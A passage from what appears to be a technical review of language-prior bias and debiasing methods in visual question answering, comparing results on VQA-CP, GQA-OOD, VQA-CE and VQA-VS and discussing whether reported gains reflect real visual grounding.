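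Teney and colleagues plotted accuracy against λ and found that yes/no and number questions accounted for most of the improvement on the test set. At λ = 12, yes/no accuracy was 83.89%, about the same as for the inverted random answers. To measure the gain without these questions, they trained and tested UpDn on "other" questions alone. The best λ then raised test accuracy from 45.96% to 47.95% and lowered in-domain accuracy from 59.14% to 56.89%. They took the small in-domain loss as a sign that the model had generalised better. That seems generous, since the loss was slightly larger than the gain on the test set.

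Two earlier methods from Teney's group had better results on "other" questions. Gradient supervision, which learns from pairs of similar examples with different answers, raised both test and in-domain accuracy by 1.4 points. Unshuffling, which divides the training data into groups with different biases, gained 4.7 points on the test set and lost 0.8 in-domain. Reversing the prior would not produce either pattern. However, unshuffling did best on the VQA-CP test set when it divided the data by question type, which the benchmark also uses to make its split.

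### Where learned-mixin's gain lies

Clark and colleagues reran their 2019 experiments and broke down the results by answer type.

| Training method | Yes/no | Number | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 42.1% | 12.3% | 45.3% | 39.3% |
| Bias product | 43.4% | 12.3% | 45.9% | 40.0% |
| Learned-mixin | 72.8% | 14.6% | 45.6% | 48.8% |
| LMH | 72.6% | 31.1% | 47.0% | 52.0% |

These scores imply that about 29% of the test questions are yes/no questions, 15% are number questions and 56% are "other" questions. Yes/no questions therefore contributed 8.9 points of learned-mixin's 9.4-point gain, number questions 0.4 and "other" questions less than 0.2. For LMH's 12.7-point gain, the contributions were 8.9, 2.9 and 0.9 points. The "other" questions, which are hard to guess, make up more than half of the test questions but account for 2% of learned-mixin's gain and 7% of LMH's.

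On yes/no questions, learned-mixin is about ten points more accurate than guessing yes or no with equal probability. This gain may come from using the images, or from favoring whichever answer was rarer in training. Accuracy alone can't distinguish the two, because random guesses weighted toward the rarer answer score 83%.

Clark and colleagues did not change UpDn's settings or choose when to stop training, so tuning on the test set does not explain learned-mixin's gain. They disclosed that they chose LMH's penalty weight by test accuracy, which may explain some of LMH's gain. They would have preferred to use development data with a related but different shift, but none of their datasets included such data. The penalty added 3.2 points to learned-mixin's score, and about 2.5 of those came from number questions, on which inverted random answers also score well. This is roughly what one would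 expect if the tuning had favoured a penalty strong enough to reverse the prior.

VQA-CP has no validation set, and creating one is hard. According to Grand and Belinkov, Ramakrishnan and colleagues explained in 2018 that it is difficult to vary the distribution of yes/no answers across more than two sets. Held-back training examples are not a substitute, because a model can do well on them by keeping the language prior it learned in training. In Grand and Belinkov's runs on VQA-CP v1, settings that did better on the test set tended to do worse on the held-back examples. They considered taking a validation set from the test data but decided against it, partly because their results would no longer be comparable with earlier ones.

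Learned-mixin also relies on knowing which pattern the benchmark changes. Clark and colleagues presented the method as one for known biases, so this reliance is fair, but knowing that a pattern is unreliable is different from knowing that it will be reversed. Someone who deploys a VQA model may well know that tennis is overrepresented in the training data, but will seldom know that tennis will become rare. Trust weights far above 1, which LMH's penalty encourages, help mainly when the pattern is reversed.

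Even the retrained copy of LMH was much less accurate than ordinary training on VQA v2's yes/no questions, scoring 65.1% compared with 81.2%. Random answers drawn from the training frequencies score 65.6% on the same questions. Accuracy on "other" questions fell by only 0.7 points. Clark and colleagues had tuned the penalty for VQA-CP, so a weaker one might have done less harm on VQA v2. Learned-mixin without the penalty kept its yes/no accuracy at 81.2%, but only in a copy trained on balanced answers.

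### Training a model to look where people look

Another group of methods tries to improve the use of the image directly. *Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes Human Importance-aware Network Tuning (HINT), which fine-tunes a trained UpDn model using maps of where people looked. The maps came from an earlier experiment in which people sharpened parts of a blurred photograph until they could answer a question about it. They cover about 6% of the VQA data.

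1. Score each detected region by human attention, as $E_{\text{in}}/(E_{\text{in}}+E_{\text{out}})$, where the two terms are the average attention inside and outside the region.
2. Score each region by its importance to the model, using the gradient of the correct answer's score with respect to the region's features. This estimates how much the score would change if the features changed slightly.
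3. Find every pair of regions that the two scores rank in opposite orders, and add the difference between the pair's importance to the model to the loss.

Selvaraju and colleagues used gradients because a model can attend to the right region without using its content in later layers. Training UpDn's attention weights to match the maps, without gradients, gave 38.5% on VQA-CP, slightly below ordinary training. HINT reached 46.73%, about seven points above ordinary training. They attributed this gain to better visual grounding, meaning that the model bases its answers on the relevant parts of the image.

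Wu and Mooney developed self-critical reasoning (SCR) to correct errors like the "hot dog" answer to the photograph of a man eating a banana. SCR first strengthens the correct answer's dependence on the most influential object. It then weakens that object's influence on up to five wrong answers that the model ranks above the correct one. In another of their examples, bedrooms are more common than bathrooms in the training data, so a model may call a bathroom a bedroom. SCR would teach the model not to treat a sink as evidence for a bedroom.

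SCR scored 49.5% on VQA-CP when it used written human explanations to identify the important objects, and 48.5% when it used only the nouns in the question and answer. On 35.5% of the test questions, ordinary UpDn gave a wrong answer that depended on the key object more than the correct answer did. SCR reduced this to 19.6%. But most of its gain in accuracy came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 42.7% to 72.4%. Accuracy rose by 1.9 points on "other" questions and fell by one point on number questions.

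### Random regions work as well

If these methods work by directing the model to the right regions, they should fail when the regions are wrong. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested this by giving HINT and SCR misleading importance scores. One version reversed the human scores, so the regions people had ignored became the important ones. Two others used random scores, one fixing them at the start and the other redrawing them on every pass through the data. Each figure is an average over five runs on VQA-CP, where ordinary UpDn scored 40.1%.

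| Regions treated as important | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Those that people considered relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Those that people considered irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, changing | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The differences within each column were not statistically significant. The versions trained on relevant and misleading regions were either both right or both wrong on about 90% of test questions.

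Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the methods work by regularisation, which makes the training data harder for the model to fit and so causes it to lose some of its prior. Accuracy on the VQA-CP training set fell from 84.0% to 73.9% with HINT and to 75.9% with SCR. Accuracy on VQA v2, where the prior is still useful, fell from 64.4% to 61.3% with both methods.

To check this explanation, they tried a penalty that uses no regions at all. It trains the model to give every answer a score of zero, correct or not, alongside the ordinary loss:

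$$L = \text{BCE}(p, a) + \lambda\, \text{BCE}(p, 0).$$

BCE is the binary cross-entropy loss that UpDn uses for each answer, *p* is the model's output and *a* is the correct target. Applied to a fixed 1% of the training examples, this penalty raised accuracy to 48.9%, within the range of HINT and SCR. The penalty pushes each answer's score down in proportion to the model's output for it, so an output of 0.9 gets nine times the push of an output of 0.1. "No" is more common than "yes" in the VQA-CP training data but less common in the test data, so weakening "no" helps. Accuracy on yes/no questions rose from 41.1% to 69.8%, while accuracy on "other" questions rose by only 0.6 points.

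Teney and colleagues noticed another possible source of HINT's and SCR's gains. The questions with human annotations happen to have answers distributed more like those in the VQA-CP test set than those in the training set, so fine-tuning on these questions might leak information about the test answers. The misleading versions of HINT and SCR would benefit from the same leak. But the zero-score penalty performed equally well without the annotations, so gains of this size don't require a leak.

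Shrestha and colleagues also argued that a grounded model would improve on both the training and test sets. This argument is weaker, because a model that stopped using a helpful prior could lose accuracy on the training data even if it had learned to use the right parts of the image. The experiments with random regions are much better evidence because they change only the regions, not the prior or the data.

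Training UpDn with HINT and the real human maps made it rely slightly more on relevant image regions, but the improvement in accuracy did not depend on this. Shrestha and colleagues counted a correct answer as badly grounded if the region it depended on most was not among the three most relevant. With the real maps, 70% of HINT's correct answers were badly grounded, a lower share than with misleading maps. For SCR, the share was 80%.

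### Were the visual features good enough?

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, replied that these methods had never been tested fairly. If the object detector mistakes a cow for something else, training a model to rely on that region cannot teach it to answer "cow". In their experiments, only 30% of the GQA training questions came with visual features that contained everything relevant to the question. Matching regions by position alone made the problem worse, because it marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, compared with 2.6 when the content also had to match.

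They replaced the usual features with word vectors for each object's name and attributes, which made errors easy to find and correct. They added missing information and corrected errors in the training data, but left the test features as the detector produced them. The table shows UpDn's accuracy on a version of GQA with changed priors for test questions whose features contained the relevant content. AttAlign trains the attention weights to match the relevant objects, and VisFIS combines several training goals, including some that use images with relevant or irrelevant objects removed.

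| Grounding method | Original training features | Corrected features and regions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9% | 62.5% |
| HINT | 54.8% | 64.2% |
| SCR | 56.1% | 64.3% |
| AttAlign | 55.3% | 66.2% |
| VisFIS | 57.6% | 68.8% |

With the original features, HINT and AttAlign did slightly worse than no grounding method. With corrected features, all four grounding methods helped. This supports Reich and Schultz's main point, but most of the benefit for HINT and SCR came from the better features. Correcting the features added 6.6 points without any grounding method, while HINT and SCR added less than two more and VisFIS added 6.3. The VisFIS score fell by 2.4 points when the researchers matched regions only by position, so accurate guidance mattered for that method.

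When Reich and Schultz repeated their experiment on VQA questions with human attention maps, they found no consistent benefit. Conditions were less favourable there, because the COCO annotations name only 80 kinds of object and many of the questions require common sense. Their results show that grounding methods can work under favourable conditions, but they do not overturn Shrestha and colleagues' finding that HINT and SCR did not owe their published gains on VQA-CP to grounding.

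### Correct answers from the wrong part of the image

Even if yes/no and number questions are too easy to game, accuracy on "other" questions might still show that a model used the relevant part of the image. In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) tested ordinary UpDn on about 15,000 VQA-CP test questions with human attention maps. They altered the objects in the model's input to see whether its answer depended on the relevant ones. Here an answer counts as correct if at least one of the ten annotators gave it.

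UpDn answered 14.2% of the questions correctly with good grounding and 36.2% correctly with bad grounding, so 72% of its correct answers did not properly depend on the relevant objects. On "other" questions alone, the share was still 61%. For a small version of LXMERT, the share was 78% overall and 68% on "other" questions.

A model with bad grounding may still use the image. In an example from Shrestha and colleagues, several models correctly answered that a swimmer in a photograph was surfing, though some had not relied on the region with the swimmer. Those models may have relied on waves or a board instead. They would then be using the image, but through a shortcut that VQA-CP leaves intact.

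Reich and Schultz built a test to rule out more of these shortcuts. They took GQA questions whose answer names an object, such as a cat, and changed the object's features but not the question, so that the correct answer became "dog" or "bird". UpDn scored 40% on the original questions and 16% on the altered ones. It gave correct answers with bad grounding on fewer than 4% of the altered questions, so a high score on this test is much better evidence that a model uses the relevant objects. Training on corrected features raised UpDn's score to 64% without changing the answer frequencies in the training data. The test represents images as lists of word vectors, however, so it is weak evidence of how well a model recognises objects in real images.

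### Using VQA-CP more carefully

Teney and colleagues did not want researchers to abandon VQA-CP. A large drop from in-domain to test accuracy still shows that a model depends on the pattern the benchmark changes. Inverted random answers also scored only 0.02% on "Other" questions, which shows that these questions are hard to answer by naive guessing. They proposed the following rules.

- Test the same trained model on both kinds of data, holding back 8,000 training examples for the in-domain test.
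- Base conclusions on "other" questions. Training on these alone is acceptable, takes about half the time and usually raises accuracy on them slightly.
- Tune the baseline as carefully as the new method.
- Check that a stronger version of a penalty has a larger effect.
- Average small gains over several runs with different random seeds.

Shrestha and colleagues recommended also reporting accuracy on the full training set, which exposes methods that gain by fitting the training data poorly. Teney and colleagues recommended that new benchmarks include several kinds and degrees of distribution shift, so that a method could not raise every score through a single reversal of the answer distribution.

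These proposals did not quickly change practice. In 2022, Si and colleagues found that nearly all methods for VQA-CP still used the test set to select models. They also criticised methods that add training examples to balance the answers, because this removes the shift that the benchmark is meant to test. *Integrating Object Interaction Self-Attention and GAN-Based Debiasing for Visual Question Answering* (2025) still describes the VQA-CP datasets as "a rigorous testing ground" because of their skewed answers, and also reports results on the standard VQA datasets.

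## Do the gains carry over to other benchmarks?

The gains mostly do not carry over. Between 2020 and 2022, three groups of researchers built benchmarks that test for shortcuts without reversing the training answers, and tried learned-mixin on each. On the questions where guessing should fail, learned-mixin gained less than a point at best on two benchmarks and lost about ten points on the third.

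Each benchmark consists of difficult questions selected from an ordinary test set, with the training data unchanged. The same trained model can therefore be scored both in-domain and on the difficult questions, without the second training run that VQA-CP requires.

### Rare answers in groups of similar questions

Kervadec and colleagues built the first of the three, GQA-OOD, in 2020 from GQA's validation and test questions. It treats a question as difficult if the correct answer is rare for that kind of question, such as a question about a blue rose or a red violet.

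1. Put questions with the same form and subject, such as those about the colour of roses, into one group. GQA's annotations already define these groups.
2. Measure how evenly the answers in each group are spread, using their entropy divided by the largest entropy possible for that number of answers. Keep the groups that score below 0.9.
3. Split the answers in each group into head and tail, again at 1.2 times the average number of questions per answer.

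Suppose that ten questions about roses have the answers red (seven times), white (twice) and blue (once). The evenness score is 0.73, so the group stays in. The average is 3.3 questions per answer, which puts the limit for tail answers at 4. White and blue are both under that limit.

The test set has 1,733 head questions and 1,063 tail questions. A larger validation set is split the same way, so researchers can choose settings on shifted data without using the test set. The table gives accuracy for UpDn trained on the balanced GQA data.

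| Training method | All | Tail (rare answers) | Head (common answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 46.4% | 42.1% | 49.1% |
| RUBi, question-only network kept at test time | 46.7% | 42.1% | 49.4% |
| RUBi | 38.8% | 35.7% | 40.8% |
| Learned-mixin | 34.5% | 32.2% | 35.9% |
| Bias product | 33.1% | 30.8% | 34.5% |

The learned-mixin row is for the version without the entropy penalty. Kervadec and colleagues also tried the penalty, which lowered accuracy further. They contrast these results with 52.0% on VQA-CP, but that figure matches the published score for LMH, the version with the penalty. Learned-mixin without the penalty scored 48.7% on VQA-CP, so the contrast is almost as large when the same version is compared.

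Learned-mixin did weaken the prior. The gap between head and tail accuracy shrank from 7.0 points to 3.7, but only because accuracy fell more on common answers than on rare ones. On the very rarest answers, the debiased models did about as well as ordinary UpDn. For the test question "Which kind of clothing is white?", the correct answer was "glove". Ordinary UpDn answered "coat", and the versions trained with learned-mixin and the bias product answered "long sleeved", which isn't a kind of clothing.

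Removing a prior should not make rare answers harder to recognise. The ten-point loss on them may instead come from the bias-only model. For VQA-CP this model is a table of answer frequencies for 65 question types, but for GQA the researchers based the table on the small groups described above. These groups average fewer than four questions each in the validation data, and many of the training groups must be tiny too. If a group has only one training question, the table gives that question's answer a probability of 100%, because the table's only data for the group is that same answer. The main model then has almost nothing to learn from the example, and training would favour a higher trust weight. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

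RUBi's two rows suggest a related problem. RUBi scored no lower when Kervadec and colleagues kept its question-only network at test time. As with the bias product, training does little to correct the main model when it favours answers that the question-only network already rules out, and these errors matter only when that network is removed. With the network's mask in place, RUBi is much like an ordinary VQA model with a second route from the question to the answer.

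So RUBi lost 6.4 points on rare answers because it discarded knowledge that was useful for them too. Keeping the network did not hurt performance on VQA-CP either. This version scored 47.6%, compared with 44.2% for ordinary RUBi, although its runs varied by 3.7 points.

### Questions on which simple rules fail

GQA-OOD defines rare answers by the question alone. In *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) looked for shortcuts that also involve the image. They built their benchmark, VQA-CE (for "counterexamples"), in four steps.

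1. Turn each VQA v2 training example into a list of the words in the question, the objects that a detector finds in the image, and the answer.
2. Find combinations of these items that occur together in at least about eight examples.
3. Turn each combination that includes an answer into a rule. For example, "what", "sport" and a racket give "tennis". Drop rules that are right less than 30% of the time, and longer rules that are less accurate than a shorter one with the same answer.
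4. Apply the rules to the validation set, and keep the questions for which at least one rule applies but every such rule gives a wrong answer.

The tennis rule was right for 98% of the 667 training examples it matched. It fails on "What sport field is in the background?" when the photograph shows a racket but the field is for soccer.

This procedure found about 1.1 million shallow rules, about 90% of which combine words with objects. No rule correctly answers 63,298 of the 214,354 validation questions. A simple vote among the most reliable rules still scored 42.26% on the whole validation set, close to a question-only network's 44.12%.

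The next table shows results after training on VQA v2. Two of the methods, the zero-score and wrong-photograph penalties, began as deliberately crude checks on VQA-CP.

| Model or training method | All | Every rule fails | Some rule works |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn, ordinary training | 63.52% | 33.91% | 76.69% |
| RUBi | 61.88% | 32.25% | 75.03% |
| Zero-score penalty | 62.96% | 33.26% | 76.18% |
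| LMH | 61.15% | 34.26% | 73.12% |
| CSS with LMH | 53.55% | 34.36% | 62.08% |
| Wrong-photograph penalty | 63.34% | 34.41% | 76.21% |
| ViLBERT, pretrained | 67.77% | 39.24% | 80.50% |

LMH gained 0.35 points on the counterexamples, or about 220 questions, but lost 3.57 points on the easier questions, or about 5,300. Adding CSS gained another tenth of a point on the counterexamples but lost another 11 points on the easier questions. The wrong-photograph penalty, one of the two crude checks, was the best of the debiasing methods.

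Even LMH's small gain is doubtful, because it shrank to 0.05 points when Dancette and colleagues replaced the detector's labels with human ones. Their LMH may also be a weaker version of the method, since it lost only 2.4 points on the full VQA v2 validation set, compared with seven in Clark and colleagues' experiments.

A low score on the counterexamples does not prove that a model follows these rules, because the counterexamples differ from the rest of the questions in other ways. Most yes/no questions are in the easier part, and many of the counterexamples begin with "what", "where" or "why". Some were included by mistake, for example because the detector mistook a scooter for a skateboard.

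Dancette and colleagues' direct comparison of the models' answers with those of simple rules is better evidence. One rule answers "skateboarding" when the question contains "what", "this" and "sport" and the image contains a skateboard. It matched 31 validation examples and was wrong on four of them. UpDn and ViLBERT gave the same answer as the rule every time, whereas a question-only model mostly answered "baseball". However, the researchers chose this rule and ten others because these rules agreed best with the models, so the examples don't show how common such agreement is.

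### Nine shortcuts at once

In 2022, Si and colleagues built VQA-VS (for "varying shortcuts") to test several kinds of shortcut separately. They merged the VQA v2 training and validation data and split them at random into 70% for training, 5% for validation and 25% for the in-domain test. They then drew nine overlapping OOD sets from the test questions.

Each set belongs to one possible shortcut, such as the question type, a keyword in the rest of the question, or an object in the image. The keyword for a question is the word *w* that goes most closely with its correct answer *a*, as measured by

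$$\log \frac{f(w,a)}{f(w)\,f(a)/K},$$

where *f* counts the examples that contain the word, the answer or both, and *K* is the number of examples in the dataset. "Banana" would score highly with "yellow", for instance. The researchers chose the key object in the same way from the 81 kinds in their annotations. They grouped the test questions by each feature or combination of features, and took the rare answers from the unbalanced groups just as for GQA-OOD.

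They also picked the best saved version of each model by its accuracy on in-domain validation data, arguing that developers do not know in advance how their data will shift. For VQA-CP, however, they followed the usual practice and selected on the test set.

Besides LMH, they tried two variants with other bias-only models, one that sees the whole question and one that sees only the image.

| Test set | UpDn | LMH | LMH, whole-question bias | LMH, image-only bias | LXMERT |
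|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question type | 32.43% | 33.36% | 31.42% | 31.77% | 36.46% |
| Keyword | 45.10% | 43.97% | 45.23% | 44.35% | 51.95% |
| Two keywords | 56.06% | 54.76% | 56.57% | 55.62% | 64.17% |
| Question type and keyword | 55.29% | 53.23% | 56.10% | 54.96% | 63.22% |
| Object | 33.39% | 33.72% | 32.19% | 33.12% | 37.69% |
| Two objects | 41.31% | 41.39% | 39.96% | 40.74% | 46.40% |
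| Question type and object | 46.45% | 46.15% | 45.37% | 46.17% | 53.54% |
| Keyword and object | 54.29% | 51.14% | 54.39% | 53.80% | 62.46% |
| Question type, keyword and object | 56.92% | 54.97% | 57.37% | 56.87% | 67.44% |
| Mean of the nine | 46.80% | 45.85% | 46.51% | 46.38% | 53.70% |
| In-domain | 65.20% | 56.89% | 64.01% | 64.67% | 72.21% |
| VQA-CP | 41.57% | 52.01% | 47.12% | 40.69% | 47.19% |

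LMH gained 0.93 points on the question-type set, the one most like VQA-CP, and lost 8.3 points in-domain. It also gained 0.33 points on the object set, but this is weak evidence that it removed a visual shortcut, because 79% of the questions in the question-type set are also in the object set.

When its bias-only model took the whole question as input, LMH gained slightly on all five sets that involve keywords and lost on the other four. These two versions each helped mainly where the bias-only model matched the shortcut, and always by less than one point. The image-only version did not help on any set. Si and colleagues suggest that the biases it learned from raw visual features were not the ones linked to annotated objects.

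Other VQA-CP methods did no better. RUBi raised its base model's VQA-CP score by 11 points but lowered the mean score across the nine sets from 42.65% to 38.73%.

The nine sets separate the shortcuts only roughly. They overlap, and the 81 kinds of object used leave out most of what people ask about. The researchers also needed the correct answer to pick each keyword and object, so a model that has to find the answer may have learned to rely on something else in the same example.

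### The learned-mixin results together

The next table sets these results beside the original VQA-CP scores from Clark and colleagues.

| Test questions | Variant | Ordinary UpDn | With learned-mixin | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP | No penalty | 39.18% | 48.69% | +9.51 |
| VQA-CP | LMH | 39.18% | 52.05% | +12.87 |
| GQA-OOD, rare answers | No penalty | 42.1% | 32.2% | −9.9 |
| GQA-OOD, common answers | No penalty | 49.1% | 35.9% | −13.2 |
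| VQA-CE, every rule fails | LMH | 33.91% | 34.26% | +0.35 |
| VQA-CE, full validation set | LMH | 63.52% | 61.15% | −2.37 |
| VQA-VS, question-type set | LMH | 32.43% | 33.36% | +0.93 |
| VQA-VS, mean of nine sets | LMH | 46.80% | 45.85% | −0.95 |
| VQA-VS, in-domain test | LMH | 65.20% | 56.89% | −8.31 |

### Seven methods under the same conditions

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, compared seven methods, using the same network for every method on a given dataset and the same procedure for choosing settings. They did not include learned-mixin. They chose RUBi to represent the ensemble methods because it did better than the others in preliminary tests.

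On GQA-OOD, RUBi scored 24.1% (the mean of head and tail accuracy), compared with 44.8% for ordinary UpDn. RUBi's score is misleading because it averages three experiments in which its bias-only network received a label for the example instead of the question.

| Label given to the bias-only network | RUBi's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Head or tail | 44.1% |
| One of 115 broad groups of questions | 5.6% |
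| One of 133,328 small groups of questions | 22.6% |

The broad groups indicate what kind of answer the question needs, such as a colour or an object, so the main model may never have learned to rule out the other kinds itself. Shrestha and colleagues ran each experiment once and chose the settings using a tenth of the training data. Their results show that RUBi can fail badly with an unsuitable bias-only model, but they don't show how well the usual version does on GQA.

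The four other methods that need bias labels also did worse than ordinary training, averaging between 26.4% and 39.3%. Two methods that do not need these labels did slightly better than ordinary training. Learning from Failure, which gives more weight to examples that are hard for a deliberately biased network, scored 45.1%. Spectral decoupling, which penalises large output scores, scored 46.9%.

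The researchers also made a dataset, Biased MNIST, in which they knew every bias. A model must recognise a handwritten digit in one cell of a 3-by-3 grid. Seven other features, including the background colour, the digit's own colour and the shapes in the other cells, each match the digit in 70% of the training images but only 10% of the test images, as would happen by chance.

Ordinary training scored 42.0%. RUBi averaged 38.9% over seven experiments, each with a different feature as the labelled bias. But its scores ranged from 24.0% to 49.5%, and four beat ordinary training.

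In one of the better experiments, RUBi removed most of the bias that had been labelled but left an unlabelled one in place. With ordinary training, accuracy was 31 points higher when the background colour matched the digit than when it did not. Giving the background colour to RUBi's bias-only network cut this difference to four points, but the difference for the digit's own colour barely changed, from 36 points to 34. Labelling more features did not help, since it lowered RUBi's accuracy.

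### A debiasing method that gained on GQA-OOD

The authors of Greedy Gradient Ensemble later published results more favourable to debiasing. Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *General Greedy De-bias Learning*, found that their earlier method often overcorrected. It almost ignored examples that the biased models could answer, so the main model learned too little from them. The new version, GGD, phases the correction in. If *b* is the biased models' probability for the correct answer, the part of the loss that raises this answer's score has the weight

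$$1 - \lambda_t\, b, \qquad \lambda_t = \sin\!\left(\frac{\pi t}{2T}\right),$$

where *t* is the current pass through the data and *T* is the total number of passes. If the biased models give tennis a probability of 0.8, a tennis example has its full weight at first, 0.43 halfway through training and 0.2 at the end. For a skiing example with *b* = 0.1, the weight falls only to 0.9.

With UpDn, GGD scored 59.4% on VQA-CP and 62.2% on VQA v2. In the same researchers' reruns, LMH scored 53.3% and 58.1%, and ordinary training scored 39.8% and 63.6%. The next table shows some of their results on GQA-OOD.

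| Training method | All | Tail | Head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 46.93% | 42.73% | 49.41% |
| RUBi, with the question as input | 45.51% | 41.67% | 47.87% |
| RUBi, with the small groups as input | 20.48% | 17.51% | 22.30% |
| Spectral decoupling | 47.59% | 44.49% | 50.05% |
| GGD, best version | 49.21% | 44.67% | 52.01% |

So debiasing does not have to lower accuracy on GQA, but the gain on rare answers is small. An increase of 1.9 points on 1,063 questions is about 21 more correct answers, and this was the best of the 12 versions of GGD tested. Accuracy rose more on common answers, by 2.6 points, which looks more like a general improvement than a weaker language prior.

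RUBi also does better in this table, losing only one point on rare answers with the question as input, compared with more than six in Kervadec and colleagues' experiments. The two groups tested learned-mixin under different conditions, so its ten-point loss may also depend a good deal on the implementation.

GGD did much better when one strong bias was easy to describe. Han and colleagues tested it on Biased-MNIST, in which only the background colour is misleading. When the colour matched the digit in 99.9% of the training images, an ordinary network scored 17.4% on images with random colours, and GGD scored 70.7%. GGD's in-domain accuracy stayed above 99%. On Adversarial SQuAD, where they used an ordinary model as the biased one, GGD gained only 1.8 points.

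### Why the gains shrank

The first explanation is that reversing the training answers does not raise a model's score on the new benchmarks. LPF is a good test of this because its γ setting controls how strongly it down-weights examples with common answers. In Si and colleagues' experiments, raising γ from 1 to 5 again increased accuracy on VQA-CP by a few points. On the question-type set of VQA-VS, the same change lowered accuracy from 29.92% to 28.51%, and ordinary UpDn scored higher than both versions.

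About 70% of LMH's gain on VQA-CP came from yes/no questions, and the new tests contain fewer of these. The procedure behind VQA-VS probably leaves most of them out of the question-type set. Suppose that 1,000 questions of one type have the answer "yes" 600 times, "no" 380 times and 20 other answers once each. The average is about 45 questions per answer, so "yes" and "no" both count as common and neither gets into the tail. VQA-CE also has relatively few yes/no questions. LMH's effect on open questions was already small on VQA-CP, where it gained only 1.7 points on the "other" questions, not far from its 0.9 on the question-type set of VQA-VS. Part of the contrast between the benchmarks therefore comes from their different mixes of questions.

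A second explanation is that LMH's bias-only model uses only the question type, while many shortcuts also involve the image. This fits the results on VQA-CE, but it cannot explain those on GQA-OOD, where the groups depend only on the question and the bias-only model used the same groups. It also cannot explain why LMH lost accuracy on the three VQA-VS sets that involve keywords but no objects.

One reason Han and colleagues give for the modest results on GQA is that its training data are already balanced, which leaves a debiasing method little to remove. Repeating the VQA-CE experiment on VQA v1, which lacks the paired photographs of v2, gives this some support, since LMH gained 1.09 points on the counterexamples there and 0.35 on v2. But balanced GQA still contains some bias, since a question-only network scored 34.8% on head questions in GQA-OOD and 24.0% on tail questions. Balance also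 can't explain a large loss. Learned-mixin without the penalty barely lowered UpDn's score on VQA v2, which is also balanced, so its losses on GQA probably have more to do with the bias-only model.

Some methods' results depend on how they are tuned. Si and colleagues tested SSL, which trains on questions with mismatched photographs. When they selected models on the OOD test sets, SSL beat ordinary UpDn by 0.24 points on average, but when they selected on in-domain data, it was 1.18 points behind. They did not report the same comparison for LMH, but they used its published code, so the penalty weight was probably the one that Clark and colleagues had chosen on the VQA-CP test set. A weaker penalty might have reduced in-domain accuracy less. A lack of shifted validation data can't explain the poor results on GQA-OOD, however, because Kervadec and colleagues had such data and used them.

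The reversed answers and the mixture of questions seem to explain most of the difference between VQA-CP and the two benchmarks based on VQA v2, but neither explains why learned-mixin did so much harm on GQA.

### What a correct rare answer means

All three benchmarks select their difficult questions by the correct answer, so, as on VQA-CP, a model can score low either because its vision is poor or because it relies too much on the prior. High scores are also ambiguous, because none of the benchmarks checks for the badly grounded answers that Reich and Schultz found on VQA-CP. The benchmarks also do not test the situation that suits learned-mixin best, in which a developer knows that a particular pattern will stop holding.

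### Pretrained models did better on rare answers

On VQA-VS, the pretrained LXMERT, without any debiasing, beat every debiased version of UpDn on all nine OOD sets. Its mean was 53.70%, compared with 46.51% for the best variant of LMH. LXMERT also scored 49.8% on rare answers in GQA-OOD, 7.7 points above ordinary UpDn. On the VQA-CE counterexamples, ViLBERT scored 5.3 points above UpDn.

Some of LXMERT's lead on VQA-VS may come from pretraining on the test photographs. Its pretraining data include COCO images, and Si and colleagues used the public version of the model. Kervadec and colleagues removed the GQA validation examples from the pretraining data before their comparison, so their result is more reliable.

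Pretraining raised accuracy on easy and difficult questions by similar amounts. On VQA-VS, the gap between in-domain accuracy and the OOD mean was 18.5 points for the pretrained LXMERT and 18.4 for UpDn. On GQA-OOD, LXMERT's gap between common and rare answers was 7.9 points, slightly wider than UpDn's 7.0. There is little sign that the pretrained models relied less on what was common in training.

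On VQA-CP the order was different. LXMERT with ordinary training scored 47.19% there, almost five points below the much weaker UpDn with LMH.

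## Do current vision-language models still answer from the question, and can it be corrected?

Current vision-language models often give the usual answer when the image shows something else. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, asked 16 models to count things like ears, wheels and legs. The models averaged 91.6% on ordinary pictures and 49.5% on pictures edited to change the number. Most corrections researchers have tried recover only a few points of such losses.

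### What changed after UpDn

UpDn picks from a fixed list of answers and learns its language prior from one VQA training set. A current model combines a visual encoder with a language model pretrained on web text, and generates its answer token by token. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs*, point out that the pretraining text exceeds the image-text data for fine-tuning by several orders of magnitude. The prior therefore includes general knowledge, such as how many stripes an Adidas logo has, that a table of 65 question types could not describe.

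In 2022, Agrawal and colleagues tested two early vision-language models, ViLBERT and ALBEF, both pretrained on millions of captioned images. They trained each model further on one of four datasets (VQA v2, GQA, Visual Genome and VizWiz) and tested it on all four. The questions in VizWiz come from visually impaired people.

Accuracy fell on every unfamiliar dataset. The smallest drop was 5.3 points, for a version of ALBEF trained on VQA v2 and tested on Visual Genome. Pretraining on captioned images helped in almost every condition, but the benefit was not always larger on unfamiliar data.

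Language priors explain only part of these drops. After training on Visual Genome, ViLBERT answered "helmet" when asked what a bareheaded skateboarder was wearing to protect his head, which looks like a guess from the question. But several other things went wrong too:

- The fixed answer list from VQA v2 would limit even a perfect model to 43.6% on VizWiz. Versions of ALBEF that wrote free text usually coped better with new datasets than versions that chose from a list.
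- Models depended on how a dataset phrases its questions. GQA asks "What kind of animal", while Visual Genome asks "Who is holding the Frisbee?" ViLBERT's accuracy on questions with the answer "dog" fell by 47 points between the two.
- Exact string matching rejected many correct answers. Human judges raised ViLBERT's accuracy by as much as 33.5 points, which narrowed the gaps between datasets but did not close them.

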